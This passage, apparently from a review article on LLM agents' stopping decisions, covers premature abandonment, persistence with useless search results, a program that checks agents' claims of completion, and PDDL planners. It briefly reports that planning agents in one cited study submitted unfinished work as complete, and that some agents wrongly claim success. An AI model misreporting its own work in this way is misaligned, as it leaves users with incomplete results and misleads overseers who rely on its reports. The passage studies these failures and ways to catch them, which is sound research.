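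A human player solved every level of the benchmark, but three weaker OpenAI models abandoned most of their runs before the hour was over. GPT-5.6-Terra abandoned 9 of 16 runs, GPT-5.6-Luna 10 and GPT-6-Luna 11, while GPT-6-Astra abandoned none. A model that abandons a run has not necessarily judged the puzzle impossible. Still, some models newer than those of 2023 and 2024 clearly stop too early, and the rate varies greatly between models released close together.

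### A stopping rule outside the model

Agents can also fail to act on a conclusion they have already reached. In *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) gave agents questions to answer with a search tool that sometimes returned only irrelevant paragraphs. Each agent had eight actions, including giving its answer. The tool recovered after one, two or three failures in some runs and never recovered in others, so neither abandoning it at once nor persisting to the end was always right.

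The seven agents ranged from small open models to Claude Sonnet 5. Where the group recorded their judgements, the agents called a failing tool's results useless 97–100% of the time. Yet after five such judgements in a row, five of the seven agents answered on at most 7% of questions and otherwise kept searching until the budget ran out.

Claude Haiku 4.5 reached this point on 284 questions and chose to answer only one. When the software forced it to answer there, it got 114 right from memory, or 40%. The same model gave up too early on six Blocksworld problems, so it does not have a fixed tendency to quit. But stopping meant something different in each task, because the search agent had to risk an answer from memory, while the Blocksworld agent could stop without giving a plan.

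The group then tried to change the agents' behaviour through the prompt. To see what an agent was responding to, they compared decisions at the same step:

Δ = P(answer | all results so far judged useless) − P(answer | latest judged useless, an earlier one judged useful).

Δ is positive for an agent that stops because failures have accumulated and zero for one that stops at a fixed time. A negative Δ does not necessarily indicate a fault, since an agent with some useful evidence has more reason to answer.

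One model stopped early regardless of the evidence when it was told it could answer from memory. Telling the small models their budget made them answer, but mostly on the last action. When the group doubled the budget, these models took twice as long to answer, with no benefit. Adding the rule "answer after five useless results in a row" to the prompt helped only some models, and only partly. Showing three small models a running count of their own judgements did not make them use it to decide when to stop.

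Finally, the software enforced the rule by removing every action except answering after five consecutive useless judgements. For the four open models, Δ rose from between −0.11 and −0.02 to between +0.33 and +0.37. This rise was inevitable because the rule itself produces a positive Δ. Average success also rose, by 2.6 to 9.7 percentage points for those models and Haiku 4.5, which is more informative. In 18 of 20 tests with a tool that recovered or never failed, any loss of success stayed within the five-point limit the group had set in advance. The group thus checked how much false stops reduced success, which the planner pairs in FeasiGen did not measure.

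For some models, stating the budget worked as well as the enforced rule or better, as long as extra searches were free. The enforced rule also needed three to five extra requests per question to collect the judgements, though a simple program could often extract them from the agent's notes instead.

Stopping after five failures suited this experiment because the tool never recovered after more than three. When Zhang, Wan and colleagues let the tool recover later, the rule sometimes ended the attempt just before the recovery. The rule would work poorly in Blocksworld, where every problem is solvable and a sixth plan may succeed after five failures. It reduces missed infeasibility, but would cause more early exits on problems that are hard but solvable.

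### A checker for the claim to have finished

Some agents stop because they wrongly believe they have succeeded. Liu (2026), in *When May an Agent Stop?*, describes a program that must approve such a claim before the run can end. The agent submits a form that links each part of its answer to the tool results supporting it and to any calculation it performed. The program then makes these checks:

1. The form belongs to this task and this record of tool calls.
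2. Every required part of the answer is present.
3. Each cited result exists, came from a successful call, and concerns the right object and period.
4. The calculation is a permitted one, and repeating it gives the same value.

If any check fails, the agent receives the reason and has to continue. Liu calls this design evidence-carrying termination. The agent must support its decision to stop with grounds that a program can inspect, much as it must give a validator a plan to check.

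Liu tested it with Gemini 2.5 Flash on artificial data tasks. Each task had two starting points, one with all the necessary evidence and an incomplete one that the agent could still repair. The comparison included an ordinary stopping controller and a language model that read the whole record and judged whether the task was finished.

| | Stopped too early from an incomplete position | Wrongly continued from a complete one | Completed with support |
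|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary controller | 40 of 66 | 0 of 66 | 92 of 132 |
| Language model as judge | 18 of 66 | 21 of 66 | 64 of 132 |
| Evidence-carrying termination | 0 of 66 | 0 of 66 | 97 of 132 |

The language model prevented many premature stops but also delayed finished tasks. The checking program avoided both errors. On average, it used 0.9 more decision turns and 4,653 more tokens per run than the ordinary controller. Liu designed the tasks and the checks together, so the perfect scores probably overstate how well the method would do elsewhere. Somebody also has to specify in advance what a complete answer must contain.

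A checker of this kind would have caught the planning agents in Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues' study that submitted unfinished work as complete. It would not have assessed Haiku 4.5's claims, because it covers only claims of success. Liu notes that a failed check does not prove that recovery is impossible, and leaves it to a separate rule to decide whether an agent is stuck. The equivalent requirement for planning would be an unsolvability certificate, a proof that an independent program must accept before the agent can end a run as "impossible". None of the experiments described here asked a language model to write such a certificate.

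### Handing the search to a planner

Another option is to let the model describe the problem and leave the search to a classical planner. La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents*, built such a system:

1. A language model turns the written task into a structured description and then into PDDL.
2. A planner such as Fast Downward searches for a plan.
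3. Other agents, also language models, revise the PDDL in light of error messages and the planner's output, up to four times.
4. A final agent translates the plan back into ordinary language.

The system raised GPT-5.4's success rate from 21% to 90% on one set of PlanBench problems and to 100% on three others, where the model alone had solved between 7% and 49%. Gemini 3 Flash already solved about 97% by itself and did not improve. On long Sokoban puzzles, in which the player pushes boxes through a corridor, the system raised the success rates of two OpenAI models but lowered those of two Google models. GPT-5-mini rose from about 13% to 34%, while Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from 78% to 20%.

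A planner can also prove that no plan exists by exploring every reachable state. It is therefore the only design considered here that could both find plans and settle whether a problem is solvable. However, a planner that runs out of time, as Fast Downward sometimes did on Blocksworld, has not shown whether the problem is solvable. The proof also applies only to the PDDL that the planner received.

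The three-block problem from the first section shows how a small translation mistake can matter. PDDL treats any fact missing from the initial state as false. If the model omits the fact that the arm is empty, the arm can neither lift a block nor put one down, like the robot in the unsolvable Gripper task. The planner then correctly reports that the written problem is unsolvable, even though the real problem has a six-action plan.

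A translation error can also make an impossible goal look achievable. If the user asks for A on B, B on C and C on A, and the translation leaves out the last condition, the planner returns a valid plan for an ordinary tower. Checking this plan against the original task would reveal the error, since C is not on A at the end. When the translation instead leaves out the fact about the arm, there is no plan to check. A planner's report that no plan exists therefore depends more on the translation than a plan does, because no later step tests it against the original task.

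Repeated revision could correct such omissions, but it might also turn an unsolvable task into a solvable one. None of the ten agents that La Malfa and colleagues describe is assigned to declare a task impossible. Their experiments also contained no unsolvable tasks, so the system's ability to recognise them is untested.

This difficulty would not have arisen in Göbel and colleagues' experiment because the problems were already in PDDL, so a planner could have taken over directly after an early exit.

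### Choosing a design for planning

The designs trade the two errors against each other in different ways:

| Design | Error it reduces | Main cost | Tests so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| No option to stop | False unsolvability claims | Impossible tasks use the whole budget | In a crafting game, success was 23% without the option and 20% with it |
| Fresh run after an early exit | False claims that vary between runs | More tokens and time | None; Blocksworld scores suggest 72 solved instead of 68 |
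| Report of distance to the goal | Possibly both | Needs an accurate measure of progress | None in Blocksworld; true information about lost boards helped in Bolt Unscrew |
| Forced stop after repeated failures | Missed infeasibility | False stops on hard problems | Helped with failing search tools |
| Proof required for "impossible" | False unsolvability claims | Rejects correct verdicts without a proof | A similar check worked for claims of success |
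| Classical planner | Both, if the PDDL is right | Translation errors and timeouts | Large gains for some models, on solvable tasks only |

Removing the option to stop is the simplest choice when every problem is known to be solvable. This guarantees more attempts, but it does not guarantee that they improve. The software agents that kept resubmitting the same wrong answer had plenty of budget left but did not use it.

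In a fresh run, the agent can still correctly conclude that a problem is impossible. The software could accept that verdict only if several independent runs agree. If an agent wrongly gives up on a solvable problem 6% of the time, three runs would all do so only about 0.02% of the time. However, requiring three runs to agree would also lower an 80% detection rate on an unsolvable problem to 51%. The protection is also much weaker on hard problems. If the agent gives up on a particular solvable problem half the time, all three runs will reach the wrong verdict one time in eight.

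Goal-distance feedback fits Göbel and colleagues' proposed explanation, but a poor measure could make results worse. In one Bolt Unscrew level, the agent and a correct solution had each removed four boards and had two holes free after three moves. The solution's next move released three more boards and reopened a hole. The agent filled its remaining holes and lost the level with 20 of the 24 boards still attached. A count of boards removed would not have distinguished them after the third move. In Blocksworld, counting satisfied goal conditions has the same weakness, but counting the blocks in their final positions does not.

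A simulator for Blocksworld could go further and use Gupta and Nau's method to report that a plan of at most a certain length exists from the current state. That would contradict any claim that the problem is unsolvable. But a simulator that can calculate this can also write the plan, so the language model would not be needed. Distance feedback is most useful where measuring progress is much easier than finding a plan. Blocksworld is a convenient place to test such feedback, but there is no practical need for it there.
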